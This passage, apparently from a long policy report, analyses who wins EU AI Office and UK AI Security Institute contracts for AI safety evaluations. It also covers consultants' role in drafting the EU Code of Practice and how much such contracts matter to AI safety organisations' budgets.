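| | WIK-Consult | Partner | Consultancy | Yes |
| | Spark | Partner | Unclear | Unclear |
| 6. Agentic evaluation interface | Winner unclear | | | |

### Why did Capgemini announce its contract so late?

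Capgemini announced its role on 5 November 2026, nine months after FAR.AI did. A footnote in Capgemini's press release identifies the contract as lot 2 of the 2025 tender, EC-CNECT-2025-OP-0032. Woollacott (2026), in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, reported that the AI Office had set up the consortium but did not mention the tender, so readers could easily mistake the contract for a new purchase.

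The press release doesn't give the date of the award or explain the delay. Capgemini may have won the contract in late 2025 and waited to publicise it. By November 2026, the Commission had the power to evaluate models, so the contract was more newsworthy than it would have been in January.

The Commission may also have signed this contract later than the others. Each lot is a separate award, so a losing bidder's complaint or a problem with the winner's documents could have delayed lot 2 alone. Capgemini describes much of the work in the future tense, which would fit a recent start, but FAR.AI did the same in February. If offers were binding for six months, as in the inequality tender, bidders would have had to extend them for an award after February 2026.

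Late publicity therefore seems somewhat more likely, but the evidence is thin. The contract date in the award notice would settle the question. If the Commission signed late, the AI Office may have gained its enforcement powers in August without the outside help on cyberattacks it had planned to have.

The Commission is paying for technical help with powers it already has under the AI Act. The tender does not require companies to have powerful models audited before releasing them in the EU, and such a requirement would need a separate legal basis. IT Pro suggested in the subheading of Woollacott's article that the programme could lead to mandatory audits of this kind.

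### How much went to European AI safety organisations?

At least nine of the 16 organisations in the table are European, but only SaferAI and GovAI are European AI safety organisations. Both are in lot 1, though neither leads it. SaferAI has the stronger position because it is a member of the consortium, while GovAI works for the consortium and has no contract of its own with the Commission. SaferAI also won the British direct award in October 2025.

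The winners' announcements do not include amounts, but the estimates give a rough upper limit. If lot 1 was the €2 million lot and received the whole €250,000 increase, it would be worth €2.25 million, or 24 per cent of the tender. If all six organisations received equal shares, SaferAI and GovAI would together get €750,000, about 8 per cent of the tender. Their actual share depends on how the consortium divides the work. Other European AI safety organisations may have roles in lots 3, 4 or 6 that are not yet public.

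Experience probably helped the American organisations. SecureBio already had a finished test and a contract for similar evaluations with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. European tenders often require this kind of record. Technopolis had an even more relevant reference because it had already worked for the AI Office.

However, a long history is not essential. FAR.AI was founded only in 2022 and leads one of the lots, though it is well funded and its partners cover subjects in which it does not specialise. A European organisation could also use partners in this way, but it might struggle to match FAR.AI's budget.

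These results weaken SamuelK's claim that consultancies win by default. FAR.AI's consortium won lot 1, and specialists hold at least part of the work on loss of control. The claim could still be true of lots 2 and 5, since the other bidders are not public. But the Commission had good reasons to choose consultancies there, because companies pay consultancies to test their computer security, and work on sociotechnical risks involves a lot of legal and policy analysis.

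The money can hardly have attracted Capgemini, which has more than 410,000 employees and had revenue of €22.5 billion in 2025. At that rate, it takes in the estimated value of the entire tender in less than four hours. It may value the contract more as a reference when selling AI testing to other clients.

### Results so far

None of the winners' announcements mentions a published result, partly because the contracts are recent and partly because the Commission did not commission most of the work for publication. The new tests are private, and the briefings are for officials. If the contracts follow the usual EU terms, the Commission owns the results and decides what to release.

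The standard procedure and the reporting template are the documents most likely to become public, since AI companies would want to know how the Commission will assess them. The Commission has more reason to keep the risk models secret, at least for lots 1 and 2, because a detailed account of how to use AI to make a weapon or attack a hospital might help someone do it.

The secrecy makes it hard to judge whether the Commission is getting good value, or whether the specialists in lot 1 are doing better work than the consultancies in lots 2 and 5. An enforcement case could provide the first real evidence. If the Commission fined a company or restricted a model because of a contractor's tests, the company could challenge the decision in the EU's courts, and the quality of the tests might become part of the dispute.

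## Who was paid to help write and apply the Code of Practice?

The Commission paid two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), to support the drafting of the Code of Practice. It paid nothing to the thirteen experts who wrote the text or to the AI safety organisations that commented on it. Paid and unpaid work have been harder to tell apart since the Code came out in July 2025, partly because the Commission has published at least one study of the Code under its own name.

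| Who | What they did | Did the Commission pay them? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 chairs and vice-chairs | Led the working groups and wrote the drafts | No |
| Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS | Prepared meetings and summarised comments | Yes, but the amount is unclear |
| Technopolis Group | Supported the preparation of the Code | Probably, but the contract is unclear |
| AI safety organisations and other civil society groups | Commented on the drafts | No |
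| AI companies | Commented on the drafts and attended separate workshops | No |

### Thirteen unpaid authors

In July 2024, the European AI Office announced that neither participants nor chairs would be paid (*Call for Expression of Interest*, 2024). It chose the chairs and vice-chairs from volunteers to lead four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to identify and assess the risks of the most capable models, how to reduce those risks, and how companies should manage them internally.

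The chairs had to moderate meetings, work through the participants' comments and write each draft. The call asked for a weekly commitment from September 2024 to April 2025, with periods of intensive work. Drafting continued until July 2025.

Candidates for chair and vice-chair could not have any financial or other interest that might affect their independence. Because the roles were unpaid, they also had no fee to lose by disagreeing with the Commission. But few people can give up a day or more a week for most of a year unless an employer keeps paying them. Most of the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs worked at universities or research institutes. Two of the vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, worked at organisations funded by donors, who probably paid for part of their time.

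### What the consultants did

In early July 2024, *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that outside consultants would manage the drafting process. Four weeks later, the AI Office's call described a smaller role, consisting of "logistical and administrative tasks" such as consolidating comments and coordinating participants.

The fullest account of the contract is *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that track corporate lobbying. It draws on interviews with people involved in the drafting. The Commission hired the consortium, led by Wavestone, under a framework contract from 2022.

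An AI safety organisation therefore had no open tender to answer. To get this work, it would have had to join a consultancy's bid in 2022, before the AI Office existed, or persuade one of the framework's suppliers to take it on as a subcontractor.

The price of the contract is unclear. The campaigners' report doesn't give it, and Wavestone refused to tell them what it did for the AI Office, citing its customers' privacy. If the Commission placed the order in 2024, it should have included the contract in its list of framework orders, which was due by 30 June 2025.

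In December 2025 Mateus Carvalho, a researcher in Florence, asked the Commission for documents on the drafting of the Code through AsktheEU, a website for requesting EU records. The Commission identified about eight documents on the support work, including the contract, progress reports and a final report. His original request excluded confidential contract terms, so the price could stay secret even if the Commission released everything else.

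People who dealt with the consultants told the campaigners that the consultants managed relations with participants, handled external communications and collected questions before meetings. The consultants also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. The Commission holds 354 feedback forms on the first draft alone, and at half an hour each, one person would need more than four working weeks to read them. Chairs with other jobs would have had to rely at least partly on summaries, and whoever wrote those summaries could influence which objections the chairs noticed.

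Technopolis Group, which leads lot 5 of the safety tender, says it helped the AI Office prepare the Code, but the campaigners do not name it as a member of Wavestone's consortium. It may have been a subcontractor or done research under a separate contract.

### What the unpaid work cost

AI safety organisations took part alongside companies, publishers, academics and human rights groups. Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a page it published during the drafting. Three rounds followed, and in each one participants could attend online meetings and had two weeks to comment in writing.

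Outside researchers also studied the drafts. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the third draft with what leading AI companies had already committed to or were doing. Such comparisons help when a company objects that a measure is impractical, since a competitor may already have adopted it. Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, was one of the paper's eight authors. The Partnership on AI, an American non-profit, also says it contributed significantly.

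Many civil society groups had only one or two people to follow the whole process, and some may have run out of time. Between the second and third drafts, the number of general feedback forms fell from 229 to 158, and the number for the working group on risk assessment fell from 150 to 107, both drops of roughly 30 per cent. Some participants may have been satisfied with the text by then, but the campaigners' interviews suggest that exhaustion was at least part of the reason. Participants told the campaigners about short deadlines and a third draft that arrived nearly a month late and without warning.

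No one has published how many hours AI safety organisations spent on the Code, but we can roughly estimate what that time cost. At €150,000 a year, the same figure as for the safety tender, and 220 working days, a specialist costs about €680 a day. The drafting lasted about 40 weeks. Suppose that 15 AI safety organisations took part, and that ten of them mainly sent comments. Each of the ten might have spent three days on the initial consultation, five on each of the three drafts and five on meetings, or 23 days in total. Suppose also that the other five each had one person working half-time on the Code throughout.

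| Contributors | Assumed time | Total days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 chairs and vice-chairs | 1.5 days a week for 40 weeks | 780 | €530,000 |
| 10 organisations that mainly commented | 23 days each | 230 | €156,000 |
| 5 organisations that followed closely | 2.5 days a week for 40 weeks | 500 | €340,000 |
| Total | | 1,510 | €1.03 million |

Universities and other employers bore most of the cost of the chairs. If we count only the 15 organisations and the two vice-chairs from GovAI and KIRA, the AI safety field contributed about €580,000. The number of organisations is the weakest assumption, and with 30 the figure would be €1.07 million. If lot 1 of the safety tender were split equally, SaferAI and GovAI would receive €750,000 between them over three years, on a generous estimate of the lot's value. The field's unpaid help in writing the rules may therefore have cost it about as much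 as its two European winners will earn from helping to enforce them.

Five months of one person's time would cost a small organisation about €68,000, which it could not bill to the Commission. It would need unrestricted funding or a grant for policy work to take part. The work also would not count as a past contract in a later bid. It could still make the organisation better known to officials and more attractive to consultancies as a partner, though there is no direct evidence that GovAI or SaferAI won their later work this way.

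Unpaid participants remained free to object in public. Civil society organisations protested against the third draft in an open letter to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner. Reporters Without Borders left the process, which a contractor normally could not do midway without breaching its contract.

### The complaint about the consultants

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl made two criticisms: that the drafting process favoured large technology companies, and that the consultants had conflicts of interest.

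AI companies attended separate workshops with the chairs, and 15 American companies made up nearly half of the organisations invited. About 350 other organisations could attend only the general meetings, where they submitted questions in advance, voted on each other's questions and reacted with emojis, but could not unmute themselves. They got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to a participant from the human rights group Article 19, officials said that only minor changes were still possible.

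Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, rejected this. He said that nobody received "structural favouring" and that all participants could take part through the same channels (Kroet 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). His second claim is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's own call, which had reserved the workshops for AI companies from the start. The AI Office's reason was that these companies would have to apply the Code. It had also promised to share the minutes with everyone, but the campaigners' sources said that participants never received them.

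The complaints about access continued until the end of the drafting. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, June 2025) said that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access in the final stage.

The campaigners' second criticism was about the consultants' other clients. In 2023, Microsoft chose Wavestone to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot. Wavestone won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while it was working for the AI Office. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services and describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, include Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

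On 4 June 2025 the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They argued that the Commission should have rejected any consultancy with a commercial interest in the rules. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the tender specifications ruled out contractors whose conflicting interests might harm the work. The Ombudsman had warned the Commission about a similar problem in 2020.

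The Commission does not appear to have answered this part of the criticism at the time. Regnier's reply was about access, and Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that the campaigners complained of hearing nothing back. The outcome of their case is also unclear. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three open inquiries into AI that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, described in 2026. One concerns possible gaps between the AI Act and the Code, for example on reporting energy use, but none is about the consultants.

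The campaigners documented commercial ties but did not show that the consultants altered the text. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest and that the arrangement was "not illegal", though it could be politically problematic.

The companies also lobbied more directly. Google and Microsoft sent papers to member states asking, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made that change. The consultants' summaries could have had a subtler effect, but detecting it would require comparing them with the original comments.

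If the Commission applied the conflict rule as strictly as the campaigners want, it would exclude many large consultancies from this kind of work. AI safety organisations with no income from AI companies would then face less competition, provided they could meet the financial requirements.

### Studies and meetings since July 2025

The Commission now needs people who can explain what the Code requires in practice. On 28 October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on the Code's Commitment 8. This commitment requires AI companies to decide who is responsible for managing systemic risks, to give those people enough money, staff and computing power, and to promote a healthy attitude to risk.

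The report concentrates on the first of these duties, which divides responsibility into four parts. In a typical company, the board might oversee the risks, the managers who develop a model might own them, a chief risk officer might support and monitor those managers, and an internal auditor might check that the whole system works. The report interprets the commitment's wording and purpose using related EU law, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, recommends priorities and provides a detailed checklist.

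The Publications Office lists only DG CNECT, the department that includes the AI Office, as the report's author. Officials may have written the report themselves, but it sets out a research question and a method as an academic paper would, which suggests that an outside researcher may have been involved. A contractor's name might not appear in the catalogue, because the EU normally owns the results. If the Commission ordered the report in 2026 under a framework contract, the order should appear in its list by 30 June 2027. Until then we cannot count the report as paid work for an AI safety organisation, although several employ people who could do such work.

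The companies that signed the Code set up the Signatory Taskforce, a forum for applying the Code consistently, and the AI Office chairs it. There is no sign that the Taskforce pays anyone, and the companies presumably send staff at their own expense. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

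At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how companies could assess systemic risks using data on what people do with a model after its release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Outside researchers can also contribute, as Transluce, an American non-profit that develops tools for examining AI models, did in March 2026. It is unclear whether anyone paid Transluce for this, but it probably covered the cost itself, since the taskforce is a forum for discussion and doesn't buy services.

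## What do national ministries and AI security institutes buy?

The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models itself and pays outside suppliers for parts of the work, such as test questions, volunteers for experiments and simulated cyberattacks. Most of the money has gone to companies, including several consultancies. SaferAI, whose contract was worth £63,543, is the only named supplier that is clearly a European AI safety organisation. Governments inside the EU have less reason to buy this kind of work, because the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

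### Eighteen British contracts

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so DSIT is the buyer in every contract below. The two earliest contracts date from September 2023, when the institute was still the Frontier AI Taskforce. A call-off is an order under an existing purchasing arrangement.

| Awarded | Supplier | Work | Value | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
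| Sept 2023 | Faculty | AI safety research | £487,325 | Direct award |
| Sept 2023 | Trail of Bits | Cyber evaluations | £406,100 | Direct award |
| Jan 2024 | Pattern Labs | Cyber evaluations and advice | £293,151 | Direct award |
| Jan 2024 | FutureHouse | Biology evaluations | £235,084 | Direct award |
| Jan 2024 | Gryphon Scientific | Analysis and research | £267,618 | Direct award |
| July 2024 | Deloitte | Chemistry and biology benchmarks | £400,000 | Call-off, 4 bids |
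| Sept 2024 | Pattern Labs | Further security research | About £460,000 | Unclear |
| Oct 2024 | Faculty | Study of attacks on AI systems | £298,630 | Unclear |
| Oct 2024 | Smarter Society | Running a fund for evaluations | £2.3 million | Call-off |
| Dec 2024 | Capgemini | Developing the evaluations market | £1.875 million | Call-off |
| Dec 2024 | Frontier Economics | Research on request | £3 million | Restricted procedure |
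| Feb 2025 | Amber Labs | Strategy services | £4.9 million | Call-off, 4 bids |
| Feb 2025 | Deloitte | Chemistry and biology evaluations | £950,000 | Open procedure, 3 bids |
| May 2025 | Mila | International AI Safety Report | £720,000 | Direct award |
| July 2025 | Rethink Priorities UK | Cyber and autonomy evaluations | £5 million | Call-off, 18 bids |
| Aug 2025 | Prolific | Participants for studies | £5 million | Call-off, 2 bids |
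| Oct 2025 | SaferAI | Review of risk assessment methods | £63,543 | Direct award |
| Dec 2025 | RAND Europe | AI risks to infrastructure | £348,959 | Call-off |

The contracts total about £27 million, though DSIT may spend less than the full value of those under which it places separate orders. Four consultancies (Deloitte, Capgemini, Frontier Economics and Amber Labs) account for £11.1 million, or 41 per cent. SaferAI's share is less than 0.25 per cent.

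Rethink Priorities won nearly a fifth of the money. It is a research non-profit that also works on animal welfare and global health, so reducing AI risk is not its main purpose. Counting it as an AI safety organisation would make the British market look much more encouraging.

The list is incomplete. DSIT publishes its payments above £25,000, but for April 2024 it withheld the supplier's name for at least five of the institute's payments, worth £616,000 in total. It named the suppliers for two others, Trail of Bits and Signature Science, both American. DSIT may have withheld the names to hide which dangers the institute is studying, or to protect the people who study them.

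Some of the published notices are also hard to find because a title search for "AI safety" will miss them. Officials entered the price as the title of the FutureHouse contract ("235084") and the Prolific contract ("5000000"), and the SaferAI notice is titled "Justification".

An organisation may therefore have worked for the institute without appearing in any notice. Apollo Research says on its website that it supports governments by developing technical rules for AI, but it doesn't name a contract. There appears to be no published British contract with Apollo. Apollo could still be a subcontractor or one of the suppliers whose names DSIT withheld.

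### The work that suppliers do

In the AI Office's safety tender, one consortium handles each risk from the risk model to the finished tests. UK AISI does more of the design itself and buys the parts separately.

Uplift studies need many participants. Prolific recruits and pays them, and provides the online platform. Its notice on Find a Tender lists about 20 such studies, with an average of 200 participants who each work for around four hours, or roughly 4,000 people and 16,000 hours in total. Prolific must also do the same for 20 to 40 larger studies of how AI affects its users.

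Deloitte supplies the scientific content for some of the institute's tests. Under the contract in DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), it writes chemistry and biology questions and marking schemes, and finds experts to take the tests and grade the answers. The institute gives Deloitte detailed guidance for each item. Deloitte expected to subcontract 9 per cent of the work, about £85,500, for laboratory studies. Few AI safety organisations have a laboratory, so most probably could not have done even this part.

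This was Deloitte's second contract of the kind. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) records the first, which Deloitte won against three other bidders. Deloitte's American firm had bought the business of Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity specialist, that spring, a few months after the institute gave Gryphon a direct award. The purchase may have given Deloitte expertise that its British team lacked, and it shows that a consultancy with enough money can buy a specialist instead of competing with it.

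RAND Europe's contract is for work closer to what AI safety organisations do. DSIT hired this non-profit research institute in Cambridge for six months to develop ways of spotting risks when essential services start to rely on advanced AI (DSIT, 2026). DSIT also paid Faculty, a London AI company, to map how an attacker could get into certain closed-source AI systems and what safeguards those systems had (DSIT, 2024).

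Other contracts cover management and general research. Amber Labs, a small London firm, holds a £4.9 million contract that DSIT's *AISI RU Strategy Services* (2025) describes only as strategy services for the institute's research unit. DSIT (2025) chose Frontier Economics as a research partner for two years because it wanted one supplier that would get to know the institute well. DSIT can now order new projects from Frontier Economics without another competition, which leaves fewer small projects for others to bid on.

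DSIT hired Capgemini to build up the market for AI evaluations. It paid £1.875 million for a "Strategic Business Partner" to help it work with the firms that develop evaluations, for a little over three months (DSIT, 2025). That is about 30 times the value of SaferAI's contract. Capgemini could also cite the project as relevant experience when the AI Office invited bids for its safety tender the following summer, in which Capgemini won the lot on cyberattacks.

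The contracts with Capgemini, Smarter Society, Mila and (in 2024) Faculty all end on 31 March, the last day of the British government's financial year. When a department has money left to spend in December, a supplier that can start within days has an advantage over a small non-profit, which may have to recruit first.

### How Rethink Priorities won £5 million

The largest contract with a non-profit was for evaluating models' cyber and autonomous capabilities, meaning how well they can attack computer systems and how much they can do without human help. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), Rethink Priorities UK signed it on 1 July 2025. DSIT received 18 bids, 13 from small or medium-sized organisations. It first estimated the contract at £2.5 million, then doubled that figure without explaining why.

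Quality counted for 70 per cent of the score, price for 20 per cent and social value, meaning wider benefits such as jobs and training, for 10 per cent. These weights favour a specialist that charges more but does better work. DSIT's notice doesn't include the price formula. If it was the same as the Commission's, which gives the cheapest bid full marks, a £5 million bid would lose four points to a £4 million bid and need about six more marks out of 100 for quality to make up the difference. Under the 60/40 weights in the Commission's chatbot tender, it would lose eight points and need more than 13 extra marks.

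Technical teams might underestimate the importance of social value. A bidder that scored zero for it would lose ten points, the same number it would lose by charging twice the lowest price.

DSIT ran a competition for this contract, although the notice makes it look like a direct award by classifying it as an award "without prior publication of a call for competition". DSIT used a dynamic purchasing system, a list of approved suppliers for AI services that the government's central purchasing body maintains. Suppliers can apply to join the list at any time, and departments can invite those on it to bid for particular contracts.

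Organisations that have not joined the system may never hear about these contracts, because departments don't have to advertise them publicly. But registering takes much less effort than writing a full bid, and the system does not seem to deter small bidders. DSIT received 18 bids here, compared with three for Deloitte's second contract, which it advertised openly.

### The fund for outside evaluations

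In October 2024, the institute wanted many more evaluations than its staff could write. It set up a fund to pay outsiders for them and hired Smarter Society, a small London company, to run the fund. DSIT (2025) puts the contract at £2.3 million, from 21 October 2024 to 31 March 2025. It is unclear whether this includes payments to the people who wrote the evaluations. DSIT published the contract notice on 9 October 2025, more than six months after the contract ended, so competitors could not have learned of the work from it in time.

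The fund probably paid for a bounty programme that AISI ran over the same months, although neither announcement mentions the other. AISI asked individuals and organisations for tests of what AI agents can do on their own, such as copying themselves across the internet. It also wanted to buy or license software that helps agents perform better, so that its tests would not underestimate their abilities.

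Applicants first submitted a design. If the institute liked it, it gave them £2,000 for computing costs and they built the evaluation. They got the full payment only if the evaluation met the institute's criteria. The rate was £100 to £200 per hour of development, or about £3,000 to £15,000 for a typical task.

The specialist in the earlier estimates costs about €680 a day, or roughly £75 an hour, so the payment for a successful task more than covered the cost of the work. An organisation whose evaluation failed received only the £2,000. The whole £2.3 million would have bought about 150 evaluations at £15,000 each.

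The bounty was earned revenue because the institute paid for a finished product. It suited organisations with no history of government contracts, since they only had to submit a good idea. The institute thanked METR for its guidance on the programme but did not say whether it had paid METR for this.

### Why the institute makes direct awards

Seven of the 18 contracts were direct awards. Most were small, and together they were worth £2.5 million, or 9 per cent of the total value. Five of the seven date from the institute's first months, between September 2023 and January 2024.

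The institute was in a hurry at that time. Contracts Finder (2023) links Faculty's £487,325 contract to the British government's AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. The work ran from 5 September to 3 November, the day after the summit. A full tender would have taken most of those two months.

DSIT relied on the rule about technical reasons that it later used for SaferAI. DSIT's *AI Safety Research Services* (2023) gives only one explanation, that Faculty had "a unique capability". DSIT's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023) uses almost the same words about Trail of Bits, an American security company. DSIT also cited this rule for FutureHouse, according to Find a Tender, and for Gryphon in *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety Programmes* (2024).

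Few organisations had tested AI models for dangerous abilities in 2023, so the claim is plausible. But none of these notices explains what made the supplier unique or states whether DSIT had looked for another.

DSIT's contract with Trail of Bits involved little paperwork. The *Framework Award Form* fills a few pages, and many of its entries are "N/A", including the one for a cybersecurity certificate. Both sides signed it on 14 September 2023. The contract started four days later and lasted six weeks, with an option for four more.

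A newer law, the Procurement Act 2023, requires departments to give their reasons for a contract before they sign it. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) gives the department's reasons for paying Mila, a Canadian research institute, £720,000 to deliver the second International AI Safety Report. Ministers had appointed Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, to chair the report. DSIT wanted the writers to answer to him, so it hired them through Mila, his institute.

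DSIT published its intention on 23 April 2025. It announced its decision in a second notice on 19 May and allowed eight working days for objections, so it could sign on 2 June at the earliest. The process took about 40 days.

Renewals can go faster. In June 2026, DSIT took six days between its first notice and the award notice for Avella Security, which already provided security support to the institute. DSIT said the work could not be interrupted (DSIT, 2026).

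### What a direct award means for a small specialist

SaferAI's contract shows the advantages. DSIT (2025) paid it to review the institute's methods for assessing risk, which is very close to SaferAI's usual work. SaferAI did not have to outbid anyone or find partners. It also gained a government client to name in future bids, though too late for the AI Office's safety tender, which had closed more than five weeks before DSIT signed.

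The contract was worth about €73,000. At the €150,000 a year assumed earlier, that would pay for one specialist for just under six months, which is not enough for an organisation to hire someone permanently.

An organisation cannot apply for a direct award. An official has to know its work already and believe that nobody else can do the job. Public research and unpaid advice can help, but the organisation has to pay for both in advance. If the official changes jobs, the successor may never have heard of the organisation.

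Organisations that win a first contract can be hard to displace. DSIT (2024) first hired Pattern Labs, an American AI security company, for £195,434, then raised the amount by exactly 50 per cent to £293,151, the largest increase that British rules then allowed for many changes of this kind. In September 2024, Pattern Labs started another contract, which PublicTechnology valued at almost £460,000. Within nine months, the company had won work worth, in total, nearly four times its first award.

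Faculty also received a second contract, but FutureHouse and Gryphon do not appear again in the published notices.

### Grants from the same institute

The Alignment Project is UK AISI's largest grant programme and funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the programme has £27 million and chose its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications. One recipient is LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to design safer AI systems.

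The programme is about the same size as the 18 contracts combined, but the British government provides only part of the money. OpenAI contributes £5.6 million, and the other partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, foundations and the Canadian and Australian governments.

A second programme, the Challenge Fund, offers between £50,000 and £200,000 per project. DSIT (2025) advertised it on Contracts Finder, a website for government contracts, so someone quickly counting the notices there could mistake these grants for purchases. SaferAI's contract would fall near the bottom of the fund's range. A grant from the institute may be worth more than a contract to a small organisation with its own research plans, and may leave it freer to choose its work.

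### France, Germany and other countries

Unlike UK AISI, national governments in the EU are mainly responsible under the AI Act for supervising AI products and services, such as software that ranks job applicants. They may still want to understand the most advanced models, for national security or to advise ministers, but they don't need evaluations to enforce the rules for those models.

France relies on public laboratories. Its national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, coordinates existing public bodies such as Inria, the computer science research institute, and LNE, the laboratory in Capgemini's consortium. When INESIA needs an evaluation, it can ask its own members first. These members could also compete with AI safety organisations for contracts, as LNE's EU contract shows. SaferAI is based in Paris too, but it is unclear whether any of these bodies has ever paid it.

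The British government uses a public laboratory as well. On 7 January 2026, DSIT awarded a £10.5 million contract for a new Centre for AI Measurement to the company that runs the National Physical Laboratory (Find Tender, *Centre for AI Measurement*, 2026). The centre will help companies develop and check products for AI assurance, which means providing evidence that an AI system works as it should. The contract is worth about €12 million, more than all six lots of the AI Office's safety tender combined.

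Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment bought a €60,000 plan for an AI Act authority from the consultancy KPMG, according to the Publications Office of the EU. This was administrative work. The new authority may need technical help once it exists, which would suit an AI safety organisation better.

It is unclear how much the German, Spanish, Dutch and Swiss governments buy from outside suppliers, or whether AI safety organisations are among those suppliers. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has its own AI security specialists, and Spain has a dedicated supervisory agency, AESIA. The Netherlands could turn to TNO, which is working on lot 5 of the AI Office's tender. Switzerland is outside the EU and has no AI Act duties to enforce.

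| Country | Who does the technical work? | Example of a contract | Contract with an AI safety organisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | UK AISI's own staff, with companies, non-profits and a public laboratory | Deloitte, £950,000 | Yes: SaferAI, £63,543 |
| France | Public laboratories, through INESIA | Unclear | Unclear |
| Germany | BSI's own staff, at least in part | Unclear | Unclear |
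| Netherlands | Unclear, though TNO has relevant staff | Unclear | Unclear |
| Spain | Probably AESIA's own staff, at least in part | Unclear | Unclear |
| Ireland | Unclear; a consultancy planned the authority | KPMG, €60,000 | Unclear |
| Switzerland | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Larger contracts in the EU countries should appear on TED, and larger Swiss ones on Simap, Switzerland's procurement website. Smaller contracts may not appear on either, and one the size of SaferAI's would be easy to miss. An organisation in any of these countries can also look for customers abroad, as SaferAI did in London.

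## Do contracts make an organisation's finances more secure?

Government contracts make most AI safety organisations that hold them only slightly more secure financially. The sums are small compared with the organisations' donations, and nearly all of the money is spent on the work the government ordered. A small organisation has more to gain because the same sum is a larger part of its budget, but it also finds it harder to wait for payment or absorb a loss.

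### What lot 1 pays for

SamuelK listed lot 1 of the AI Office's safety tender, which covers CBRN threats, at €1.8 million. Equal shares would give SaferAI and GovAI €600,000 between them, €150,000 less than the upper limit in the earlier estimate. The true value may be slightly higher, because the Commission later raised its estimate for the whole tender.

Over three years, €1.8 million comes to €600,000 a year, shared among three consortium members and three subcontractors. If a specialist costs €120,000 a year in salary and payroll taxes, this pays for five people, or fewer than one per organisation.

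Overheads reduce that number. The earlier estimates of €150,000 a year per person include overheads of 25 per cent on top of staff costs, which leaves enough for four people. Real overheads can be much higher. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), about 60 per cent of its spending went on staff, 20 per cent on offices and equipment, and 20 per cent on other costs such as lawyers, events and travel. An organisation with that ratio spends €80,000 on overheads for every €120,000 on staff, so lot 1 would pay for only three people. GovAI's overheads were probably higher than usual, since it was fitting out a new London office that year.

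An equal share of lot 1 is €100,000 a year, or about $115,000 at an assumed rate of $1.15 to the euro. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, so that share would cover about three and a half days of its spending.

| Organisation | Published figure | €100,000 as a share of it | Contract income in its accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Spending of $11.9 million in 2025 | 1% | None named |
| FAR.AI | Spending of $8.6 million in 2024 | 1.3% | At most 4.3% of income |
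| Cooperative AI Foundation | Spending of £1.73 million in one year | 5% | None reported |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $400,000 still to raise for 2026 | 29% | Unclear |
| SaferAI | $300,000 for its next plans | 38% | Unclear |

Few accounts show how much organisations earn from contracts. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of its American tax filing, FAR.AI had an income of $24.3 million in 2024, of which 95.7 per cent was contributions. Any contract income must be in the remaining 4.3 per cent, about $1 million, which also includes items such as interest. FAR.AI leads the consortium and may keep more than an equal share of the €600,000 a year, but even the whole amount would be only 8 per cent of its 2024 spending.

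The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity with no part in the tender, is a useful comparison. The Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* lists £2.36 million of donations in its latest annual income of £2.37 million and gives no figure for government contracts. Accounts for 2026, the first full year of the AI Office's contracts, will not appear until 2027.

The money would matter more to the two organisations at the bottom of the table, although their figures are funding gaps, not annual budgets. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent the worst outcomes from advanced AI, was seeking $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). SaferAI doesn't publish an annual budget, but according to a grant page on Manifund, it planned to use another $300,000 to hire machine-learning researchers and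 start paying its director, Siméon Campos, who was living on other grants.

A single donation can be far larger than these contracts. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI, a contractor in lot 3, $22.7 million in general support in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our funding*. That is more than twice the estimated value of all six lots combined. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for the Governance of AI* records a general support grant of almost $3 million to GovAI in February 2025, nearly nine times what an equal share of lot 1 would be worth over its full three years.

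### The cost of bidding

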